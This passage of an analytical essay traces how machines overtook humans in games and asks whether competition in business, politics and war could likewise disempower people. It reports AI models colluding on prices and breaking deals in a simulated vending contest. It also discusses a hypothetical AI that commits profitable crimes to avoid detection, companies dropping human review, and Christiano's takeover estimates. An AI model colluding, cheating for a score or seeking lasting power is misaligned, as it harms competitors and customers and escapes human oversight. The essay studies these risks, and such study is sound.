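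The person also has to recognise when the machine is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design for two tasks and got opposite results. When the task was to identify fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

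A simple model shows how well the people must have chosen between their own answer and the AI's. Let h be the person's accuracy and m the machine's, and suppose that their errors are independent. If s is the share of cases with exactly one right answer in which the person picks it, then

combined accuracy = hm + s × [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)].

For the hotel reviews, hm is 0.40 and the term in brackets is 0.48, so a combined accuracy of 69% implies that s was about 60%. Always accepting the AI's answer would have raised s to 69%, so people lowered their accuracy by choosing when to overrule it. For the birds, s was about 86%, compared with 61% if people had always trusted themselves. These figures are approximate because real errors are rarely independent.

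As machines improve, people quickly need more skill at judging when to overrule them. If the AI identified fake reviews with 99% accuracy and people stayed at 55%, they would have to pick the right answer in almost 99% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed to avoid doing worse than the AI alone. A person who is much weaker than the machine can therefore still help, but only by overruling it very rarely and for good reasons.

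A game from the 2014 freestyle tournament shows how difficult this can be. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but several of his engines rated it as no better than a draw, and he trusted them. In a later test, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest the move. Günes's opponent noticed the move's strength during the game because he was watching a different engine, Komodo.

Finally, the person needs time to intervene. Günes spent three and a half minutes on that move. Nickel points out that teams lose time operating their computers and sometimes enter the wrong move, while an engine playing alone can use all of its opponent's thinking time. In share markets, where firms win races by microseconds, a person who had to approve each order would lose every race. They could still set limits beforehand or switch the program off, since neither requires them to react faster than the machine.

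## How fast machines overtook people, and what the cases share

People are most useful as partners while machines are still near their level, so the length of that period matters. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, estimated how long machines took to progress from human beginner level to the level of the best humans in several games. The table gives its estimates for chess, draughts, Go and StarCraft. The rows for programming and poker are based on contest results and cover only the upper part of the human range.

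| Contest | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, highest machine rating above highest human rating | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the world champion | 38 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, better than the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, high professional level | about 20 |
| Competitive programming | 2022, average contest entrant | 2026, better than every human finalist | about 4 |
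| Two-player no-limit poker | 2015, behind professionals | 2017, ahead of them | under 2 |

### Where the dates come from

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with the first complete chess program, which had a rating of perhaps 800, according to a chart whose sources are unknown. By 2006 the program Rybka had reached 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, above Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating any person had achieved. Ratings from different lists are only roughly comparable, but the one-sided matches of 2005 and 2006 also suggest that programs had overtaken the best human players by 2006.

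The early record in Go is poorer because programs seldom played in rated tournaments. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs could beat beginners by 1987. The date when programs overtook the best players is firmer. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie in May 2017 are weak evidence alone, but a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. That implies a gap of about 363 Elo points, so even if Ke had been expected to score 89% against the May version, the October version would have been his equal.

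Korzekwa (2020) starts the count for StarCraft in 1998, when the game came out, based on conversations with people who write programs for it. They thought a program could beat a new player from the game's release. However, AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, and counting from that game's release in 2010 would reduce the 20 years to eight. Both counts end with AlphaStar's match against Grzegorz Komincz, who was about 13th in the main professional circuit in 2018, so neither measures how long machines took to overtake the best human players.

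Most published poker matches were against professionals, so they don't show when programs first became better than casual players. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* mentions the same problem with other programs that developers tested only against experts. The programming figure also starts above beginner level. DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the entrants in online contests in 2022, and people who enter such contests are already much better than beginners.

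### How the choice of dates changes the answer

In chess alone, machines could be said to have taken 49, 40, 21 or about six years to overtake people. The Wikipedia article *Progress in artificial intelligence* uses 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which gives 40 years. AI Impacts rejects that date because winning one match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

Starting with a club player instead of a beginner makes a bigger difference. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish list began in 1984 with a program rated 1631, slightly better than an average player, and a program passed the best humans by 2005. That is about 1,220 points in 21 years, or 58 points a year. At this pace, a program would need

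(2850 − 2500) / 58 ≈ 6 years

to get from the level of an ordinary grandmaster to that of the world's best player. An amateur could therefore have spent decades watching programs improve, while a grandmaster had only a few years between first losing to one and having no chance.

Chess programs improved somewhat more slowly after they passed the best humans. The top machine rating rose by 656 points between 2006 and 2020, or 47 a year. Programs took so long to go from beginner to champion level mainly because about 2,000 points separate human beginners from champions. AI Impacts found that in image classification, programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, perhaps because training improves people less at that task.

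A stricter end point can also lengthen the crossing. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) ends the count in 1994, when the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley, drew all six games they played before he withdrew because of illness. In 2007 researchers proved that draughts is a draw with perfect play and found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. Ending the count at perfect play would make the crossing 51 years instead of 38. In Go, the 2017 date would be too early if the standard were that no person could beat the program, because an amateur later beat KataGo by exploiting its weakness with rings of stones.

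### What AI researchers expected

Grace and others have repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines would reach particular milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in May and June 2016. Between 24 and 42 of them answered each question in the table below, estimating when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to.

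*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, which asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public. The 2022 figures come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Each date is the point by which the researchers, taken together, gave the milestone a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2022 survey | What happened |
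|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | early 2020 | not asked | 2027 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | mid-2022 | not asked | 2025 | high professional level in 2018; not met as worded by 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | early 2025 | 2024 | 2027 | met in 2020, or still unmet in 2023, depending on the judge |
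| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | mid-2019 | late 2022 | 2024 | not met by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | early 2034 | not asked | 2032 | not met by 2023 |

The surveys cannot show whether researchers foresaw AlphaGo's success, because the first one took place two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. For this reason, the Go question limits how much the machine may practise. None of the surveys covered table tennis. The closest physical contest was a five-kilometre race between a two-legged robot and the fastest human runners. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to be able to win such a race in about 12 years.

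The 2016 poker forecast was the most accurate of these, but its accuracy depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probabilities for each year and got early 2020. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the answers with a method less sensitive to extreme views and got the middle of 2021. Levermore (2023) used the median answer to one version of the question and got 2019, the year of Pluribus's match. The milestone was also vague. Pluribus played a fixed number of hands against a few professionals, whereas the main event of the World Series is a tournament with thousands of entrants, and even the best player needs a lot of luck to win it.

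The forecasts for Atari may instead have been much too late. In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games. That was five years before the date Grace and colleagues calculated from the 2016 survey, and more than 13 years before the date Zhang and colleagues calculated from the same survey. Even researchers surveyed in late 2019 did not expect the milestone until 2024. However, Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that nobody had met the milestone, which covers all Atari games, not just the standard set.

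Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, was the clearest case of excessive optimism. Researchers surveyed in 2016, 2019 and 2022 expected it to be among the first milestones met, but people were still winning in 2023. *atari early* notes that the organisers of the annual Angry Birds competition cite the survey as pressure to do better.

The StarCraft forecast is harder to score. To meet its standard, a program had to win half its games against the best players using only a video of the screen. AlphaStar came close enough that the forecast looks reasonable, but its ladder ranking did not establish that it could meet that standard.

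The 2022 survey did much worse than the first. Its respondents expected a program to be good enough for the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. A question about something that had already happened may have confused them. But they also predicted waits of four to ten years for five tasks that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT could do when it came out about three months later. Alexander's suggested explanation is that researchers pick a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, and would pick much the same number whenever someone asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if the predicted wait had stayed the same.

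*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The forecast dates for the 32 repeated milestones moved one year earlier on average, and researchers expected every game milestone within ten years. The list still included the poker question. These surveys are useful evidence of what researchers believed, but their most successful forecast, on poker, did not hold up when the same question was asked again.

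### What machines needed in order to win

We can compare the cases on six conditions: a clear score, practice that is easy to simulate, stable rules, an advantage from speed, permission for machines to enter, and money spent on the attempt. Few cases met all six.

Overtaking people required a serious attempt to do so, as table tennis shows. Engineers have built robots for the game since a 1983 competition with simplified rules, and *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes one that played full matches against people of many skill levels. But Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that they know of no robot before Sony's Ace that was designed specifically to beat professionals. They add that no industrial robot on the market had the necessary speed, acceleration and reach, so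 Sony had to pay for a new one.

A large budget was not always necessary, though. In Stratego, a training run costing a few thousand dollars succeeded where an earlier project had spent millions. Better methods can lower the cost, so a contest that is too expensive in one decade may be cheap in the next. Failures are also hard to interpret for this reason. Angry Birds may be unusually difficult for machines, or researchers may have put too little effort into it.

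A clear score was necessary to show that machines had overtaken people, but less necessary for building machines that could. Chess results served both purposes, because developers could use them to improve their programs and everyone could see who won. Persuasion has no referee, so researchers had to measure changes of opinion themselves, yet general-purpose models still did better than professional canvassers. In financial markets, such as the Indian derivatives that SEBI studied, the score is clear, but profits also reflect capital, data and skilled staff, so nobody can give a year in which machines became better traders than people.

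Machines also had to be allowed into a contest before they could win its prizes. Exchanges accept automated orders, so algorithmic firms can profit at other traders' expense. Online poker sites generally ban bots, and chess organisers bar engines from the human world championship. Programs still became better than people at both games, since researchers arranged separate matches, but these rules help explain why people can still earn a living by playing.

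### What only hastened the result

Large-scale simulated practice made a great difference in Go. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were told that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. They expected machines to need until 2034 to match the best players without this advantage. But not every contest required practice on this scale. Deep Blue relied on searching ahead. Forecasting systems, which cannot replay an election millions of times, matched the best human forecasters by using general knowledge from written text and current news. Without such practice, a machine seems to need a substitute, such as calculation or a large store of human knowledge.

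Stable rules helped specialised programs because developers could work on the same problem for decades. The solution of draughts came 13 years after Chinook's match with Tinsley, and it would have been of little use if the rules had changed in the meantime. The AtCoder finals are a counterexample, since OpenAI's system won even though contestants see new problems on the day. The kind of task stayed the same, however, because each problem required a program that a computer could test. The contests provide little evidence about what happens when the rules or scoring change partway through.

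A premium on speed was the least necessary of the six. Speed decides races to trade on the London Stock Exchange, which are far too fast for people. But machines didn't need it in Go, where Shin Jin-seo had much more time than KataGo and still needed a two-stone head start. Where speed matters, it mainly lets machines overtake people sooner. Korzekwa points out that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it cannot give commands faster than they can, so part of its early success depended on the rules of the match.

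There are only about a dozen cases, and the conditions tend to occur together, so the comparison is not a statistical test. Chess and Go, for example, both have clear scores, stable rules and practice that is easy to simulate, so we cannot tell from their histories how much each condition contributed.

### Which matches people hear about

The record also leaves out many contests in which machines did badly or never competed. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* quotes the question behind some of this research, which was how long the crossing took for skills "where machines have surpassed humans". This excludes skills that machines have not yet mastered, some of which will turn out to have the longest crossings. The average for completed cases therefore probably underestimates how long the crossing will take in a new contest. In table tennis, 43 years after the first robot competition, the robot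 Ace still lost every match to a man whose best world ranking was 296.

Laboratories also decide when to hold a match and whether to publicise it. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of winning each match against a champion. Its chance of winning at least one of three independent matches is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

If a program's wins are publicised and its losses are not, it will seem to have overtaken people while it is still the weaker player. Matches announced beforehand are better evidence because the organisers cannot easily hide a loss. That is why the record includes Claudico's defeat in 2015 and OpenAI Five's at the 2018 Dota 2 championship. DARPA, however, publicised its 2023 flights between a computer-controlled F-16 and a human pilot without saying who won.

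Developers also tend to choose contests that suit their methods. A program can play millions of games of Go, whereas practising a negotiation between two real companies is slow and expensive. The 2016 survey offers a partial check on this, because Grace and colleagues chose the milestones before anyone knew the results. Levermore judged that machines had met ten of the 32 by February 2023, when researchers had expected about nine. Progress was faster than expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics. Based on the median answers, four game milestones should have been feasible by then, but only poker had been met.

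Even this list favoured games that AI researchers already used as tests, so it was not a random sample of human contests. It also left out programming competitions, where machines went from average to the top in about four years.

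## Does the pattern extend to competition in general?

Companies, political parties and armies also compete, and some researchers expect machines to overtake people there as they did in chess. The argument has four premises:

1. Machines overtake people in contests that have a clear score, cheap practice and developers willing to pay for the attempt.
2. Business, politics and war are contests of this kind, or developers can make them so.
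3. Rivals who keep people in charge fall behind rivals who hand decisions to machines.
4. Those who fall behind lose control of money, territory and other resources.

If all four hold, people could lose most of their influence without any machine attacking them. Matches and trading records are good evidence that machines win certain kinds of contests, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because a match has a fixed end, both sides accept the rules, and the loser keeps their home and their right to vote.

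### The case for extension

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how companies might hand control to AI systems one step at a time. At first, employees check a system's work carefully. After months without an error, the company saves money by ending the checks. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to hand over control lose ground to those that agree.

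Hendrycks also expects competition to shape the machines themselves. Natural selection requires variation, copying and differences in success, and he thinks AI systems will have all three. Companies will give their systems different goals and limits, and rivals will copy whatever works. A system told only not to get caught can do everything a law-abiding system can and also commit profitable crimes. It should therefore earn more and spread, even if nobody set out to build a criminal system. For the same reason, it would not be enough for only some developers to build safe systems.

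This argument shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength. The extra options are worth little if courts catch most offences and the fines exceed the gains. Customers may also pay more for a system they can trust. Hendrycks presents the sequence as a speculative story, so it is not evidence that companies will behave this way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems become selfish. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose one of their reasons to look after people. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, as when a company that no longer needs workers spends its profits on lobbying. The paper argues that all this could happen without any single great advance in AI.

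*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is questionable because people who are losing their jobs can vote, strike and oppose new data centres while they still have some power, and unrest would disrupt the factories and electricity that AI development depends on. A slow loss of influence gives people more time to react than a sudden one, though it may be harder to notice.

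### How far business, politics and war resemble games

Profit gives business a score, but it is noisy and may take years to reflect a decision, and practice is expensive. Much of business is also positive-sum. Two builders who bid for the same contract are in a zero-sum contest, but the winning builder and the client both gain.

An election is more like a game than governing is, because it has a clear result and only one candidate can win each seat. Governing has no agreed score, and a party that wins votes by making promises still has to decide what to do afterwards.

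In war, unlike in games, both sides can lose. A weak country can sometimes deter a strong one by threatening to do more damage than victory is worth, an option a losing chess player doesn't have. An army run by better decision-makers might therefore win more battles without being able to impose its will.

Developers can make business or war more like a game by simulating it, but a system may learn habits that work only in the simulation, such as risking collisions, which helped win DARPA's simulated dogfights. A simulated market could reward a company for cheating its customers if the simulated customers never sue.

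The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, thinks this may not protect people for long. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with little chance of competing. He expects superintelligent systems, meaning ones far better than people at almost everything, to learn well from experience in the real world. If so, business and war would not need to resemble games for machines to win at them. Forecasting, described earlier, is a partial precedent.

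### Tests with AI-run businesses

Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business. In the first version, from early 2025, one person also ran the business and finished with about $840. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended below the $500 it started with. One attempt by one person is a poor measure of human ability, so the result mainly shows how unreliable the model was.

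The second version of Vending-Bench covers a simulated year, and a model's score is its average over five runs. It adds complications such as adversarial suppliers and delays, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a simulated competition reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

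An example shows why such agreements are attractive and fragile. Suppose two machines sell drinks that cost $1 each, and 100 customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $3, each sells 50 drinks and earns $100. If one cuts its price to $2.50, it sells all 100 and earns $150, while the other earns nothing. If both charge $2.50, each earns $75. Together the sellers earn $200 when both charge $3 and $150 when both charge $2.50, so their contest is not zero-sum.

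The result only partly supports Hendrycks's argument. Without human supervision, the models tried to fix prices, which is illegal for real competitors in most countries. But the model that proposed the agreement and then broke it did not finish first, so the least scrupulous behaviour was not obviously the most profitable.

*Market-Bench* (2026) tested 20 models as competing retailers that set prices and wrote advertising slogans. Only a few consistently increased their capital, and many roughly broke even, although the models' slogans matched buyers' interests about equally well. Small differences in skill can apparently produce large differences in profit when sellers compete for the same customers. *Market-Bench* and the August vending test compared models only with one another, so they do not show whether a human shopkeeper would have done better.

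Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts and free goods. That model was much weaker than those of late 2026, but the failure resembles the attacks on KataGo. Real customers, unlike simulated buyers, can keep inventing new tricks.

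A better test would give human teams, AI systems and mixed teams the same starting money in the same market, with real customers and enough time for each competitor to study the others. It would also have to count the cost of the people and the computing, because a system that earns 10% less than a human manager but costs a hundredth as much may still drive the manager out of business.

### Limits to superhuman skill

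In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that few tasks leave as much room for superhuman performance as chess does. They expect AI, like electricity, to have large effects through gradual adoption under human control. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

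In forecasting, their reason is that chance limits everyone. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts f, their expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the same for every forecaster. If p is 0.80, a perfect forecaster, who gives the event 80%, scores 0.16 on average, and one who gives it 75% scores 0.1625. No machine, however intelligent, can average better than 0.16 without information that changes the probability.

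This limit offers little protection in a zero-sum contest, where only the difference between the competitors matters. If a contract that pays $1 has an 80% chance of paying and sells for 75 cents, the buyer gains an average of 5 cents before fees, about 7% of the price, and the seller loses the same amount. A trader who can find many such contracts will make money steadily, even though the two sides' Brier scores hardly differ.

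Later results have weakened the forecasting prediction without clearly refuting it. By autumn 2026 AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters, but not meaningfully better. Some were already profitable. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes someone whose system was beating the stock market by 25% and prediction markets by similar margins, with a stock portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose. Alexander acknowledges that the stock-market result could be luck, but the success on prediction markets makes that less likely.

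*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* grants that forecasting may have a low ceiling, but argues that chess, mathematics and programming are a better guide to most other skills. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor chose an unusually favourable test. The same essay doubts that AI is superhuman at persuasion. The experiments in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers are evidence against that doubt, at least for short text conversations.

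Those experiments do not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, however, because giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is hardly against the donor's interests. Testing the prediction would require measuring whether AI can persuade people to do something they would regret, such as make a bad investment, and few ethics committees would approve such an experiment.

### How quickly human-led rivals fall behind

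Even a superior machine takes time to change an industry. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages: capabilities improve, developers build products, early users adopt them, and organisations change how they work. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. It took 40 years to develop factories that used electricity's main advantage, the ability to put power wherever it was needed.

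*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI can differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are slow at first. Narayanan partly allows for this by limiting his claim to the period before any sharp break, such as AI systems building better successors (recursive self-improvement).

Competition can also shorten the last stage. An established company has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, while a new one can organise itself around AI from the start. High-frequency trading firms adapted quickly because slow firms lost money immediately. Hospitals and courts face less of this pressure and have legal duties that trading firms do not.

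The advantage of removing people depends on what they were doing. Suppose a review costs $100 and catches every mistake, and each mistake would cost the company $50,000. If the AI makes a mistake in 1% of decisions, each review saves an average of $500 and is worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, each review saves only $50, so a company that keeps reviewing every decision is on average $50 worse off per decision than a rival that stops. This is the mechanism behind Hendrycks's story, and it can operate even when no one is careless.

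Now suppose each mistake also costs other people $200,000. Reviewing every decision would then save society $250 at an error rate of 0.1%, so the company stops reviewing too early. A law that makes it pay for the whole loss would give it a reason to keep the reviewer. Such a law works less well if the damage is irreversible or the company can't afford to pay.

Even a large advantage may take years to change who controls an industry. Suppose human-led and machine-led companies start at equal size and grow by 5% and 10% a year. After n years the machine-led share is

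1.10^n / (1.10^n + 1.05^n),

which reaches 90% after about 47 years. If the machine-led companies grow by 25% a year instead, it takes about 13.

In the slower case, the human-led companies end up with a tenth of the market but grow to ten times their original size. People can therefore fall behind in a growing economy and still become much richer, which is impossible in poker. Their share still matters for things that do not grow with the economy, such as land and political influence. If land prices rise in line with total wealth, people whose share of wealth falls from 50% to 10% can buy only a fifth as much land as before.

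### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gives economists another reason to doubt that weaker competitors lose everything. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every task, because each can specialise in the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose a machine can write 10 reports or check 20 invoices in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or check 10 invoices. If a report sells for $4, an hour of machine time is worth $40. A person who checks 10 invoices saves half an hour of machine time, worth $20, so a company gains by hiring the person at any wage below $20 an hour. Writing reports would earn the person only $4. In general,

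highest wage = (person's output per hour / machine's output per hour) × price of a machine hour.

The person benefits only as long as machine time is scarce. If companies build so many data centres that a machine hour costs $2, checking invoices is worth $1 an hour. A person who needs $10 an hour for food and rent can no longer live on this work once a machine hour costs less than $20. If the machine also becomes twice as fast at invoices, the wage halves at any given price of machine time. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but the person's wage may still be too low to live on.

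The formula may not apply to some work because customers want a person to do it, as audiences still pay to watch human chess players. The machine's output is then not a substitute, however cheap it becomes. How many people could earn a living this way depends on what customers want, which we can't learn from the history of games.

Comparative advantage also doesn't help the weaker side in a zero-sum contest. An AtCoder finalist can't win by concentrating on the problem where the machine's lead is smallest, because the two are not trading. Countries at war can't divide tasks between them for mutual gain either. The principle applies only if the stronger side prefers trade to taking what it wants, which usually depends on law or on what it would lose by using force.

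### Copying the machine's strategy

People who can't beat a machine unaided might still keep their position by using machines of their own. In 2019 Christiano called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof technique in game theory.

The first player in Chomp has a winning opening move on any board with more than one square. Suppose the first player takes only the square farthest from the poisoned one. If this move does not win, the second player must have a winning reply. But the first player could have opened with that reply, which would also have removed the farthest square and left the same position. The proof doesn't identify the winning move, which can be hard to find, as the AlphaZero-style system's failures showed.

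Christiano applied similar reasoning to a world in which hostile AI controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. Suppose people divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and AI as capable as the hostile system. If every group copies the hostile AI's strategy for gaining influence, then by symmetry each should do as well as the hostile AI, and people should keep about 99%. They don't need to know what they ultimately want, as long as they acquire influence they can use later for many purposes.

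He also listed ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build capable AI that does what they want, and so lack the means to copy the strategy. People are also fragile, so a hostile AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equally effective threat to make in return. Those who care less than the AI about the distant future may spend resources that it would invest. In a later discussion, Christiano added that people may hand resources to an AI whose goals differ from theirs because it seems like a good idea at the time.

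An AI that defers to its users may also inherit their mistakes. If a user rejects a good plan because it looks strange, a hostile AI with no user to satisfy has an advantage. Christiano answers that a good assistant would follow what its users would want after reflection, including their wish to stay in control. This would reduce the problem, but nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant reliably.

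*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the observation that humanity had all the power before AI existed. It argues that people who wanted to keep that power would irreversibly give some of it up only by mistake. The argument overlooks that a group can lose power without any member making a mistake by their own standards. Each company that stops reviewing an AI's decisions may be acting sensibly given what its rivals do, even if everyone would prefer that they had all continued.

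### Christiano's view in late 2026

By late 2026 Christiano was much more worried about losing control of AI than about people with reliable AI losing a fair race. In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the chance of losing control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He thought no single current method had better than even odds of letting people control it.

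In a lecture published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said there was a "high risk" of a takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He thought the chance would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He emphasises that these figures are personal judgements.

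Two developments changed his mind about the speed, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). AI systems had made striking progress in mathematics and computer science, and Anthropic data examined by the evaluator METR suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled within a year. This could be the start of the break that Narayanan excludes from his claim. If so, the decades that factories took to adapt to electricity would be a poor guide.

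The same commentary describes how a dangerous incident might end without a takeover. An AI that cheats to get a high score might stop once it has the score, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it. The risk of a takeover therefore depends largely on whether systems that cheat on a task also have the goal of lasting power. Game results provide no evidence about such goals, because KataGo has none outside the game of Go.

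Christiano's position also reverses the usual direction of strategy-stealing. He worries that if a careful developer pauses while it has a powerful model, a rival could steal the model and continue. The careful developer would then lose its lead and the time it had hoped to gain. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience there are risks in not using AI while other companies and countries do.

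### Law, ownership and control of entry

Unlike game players, people in business and politics can change the rules they compete under. Shin Jin-seo could not limit how far KataGo looked ahead, but a government can require a person to approve certain decisions, restrict who may own an AI system, or keep machines out of a profession. Chess organisers already bar engines, and an exchange could end races between fast traders by processing orders in batches.

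Ownership matters because a machine's victory in a contest for money transfers wealth from some people to others. When programs profited from Indian options traders, the money went to the owners of the trading firms and other investors. If everyone owned shares in the winning firms, or if governments taxed the profits and distributed them, people could lose every contest and still receive much of the gain. Without either, the gains may go to a small group.

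These protections are weakest in the situations Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Owners remain in control only if they can tell what their systems are doing and can replace them. Voters can demand a tax on AI companies, but a government that depends on those companies for revenue and defence may have reason to refuse. People therefore have to put the protections in place while they still have enough influence to enforce them.

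Limits on automation are also harder to maintain between countries than within one. A city can inspect its taxis, and a stock exchange can disconnect a firm that breaks its rules, but no comparable authority governs rival armies. Two governments might agree to keep people in charge of their weapons, but each would have to check that the other's operators could refuse an order to fire. If a few seconds' delay could decide a battle, either side would gain by secretly letting its weapons fire without approval, and an inspector who saw operators at their desks would not know whether their approval was still required.
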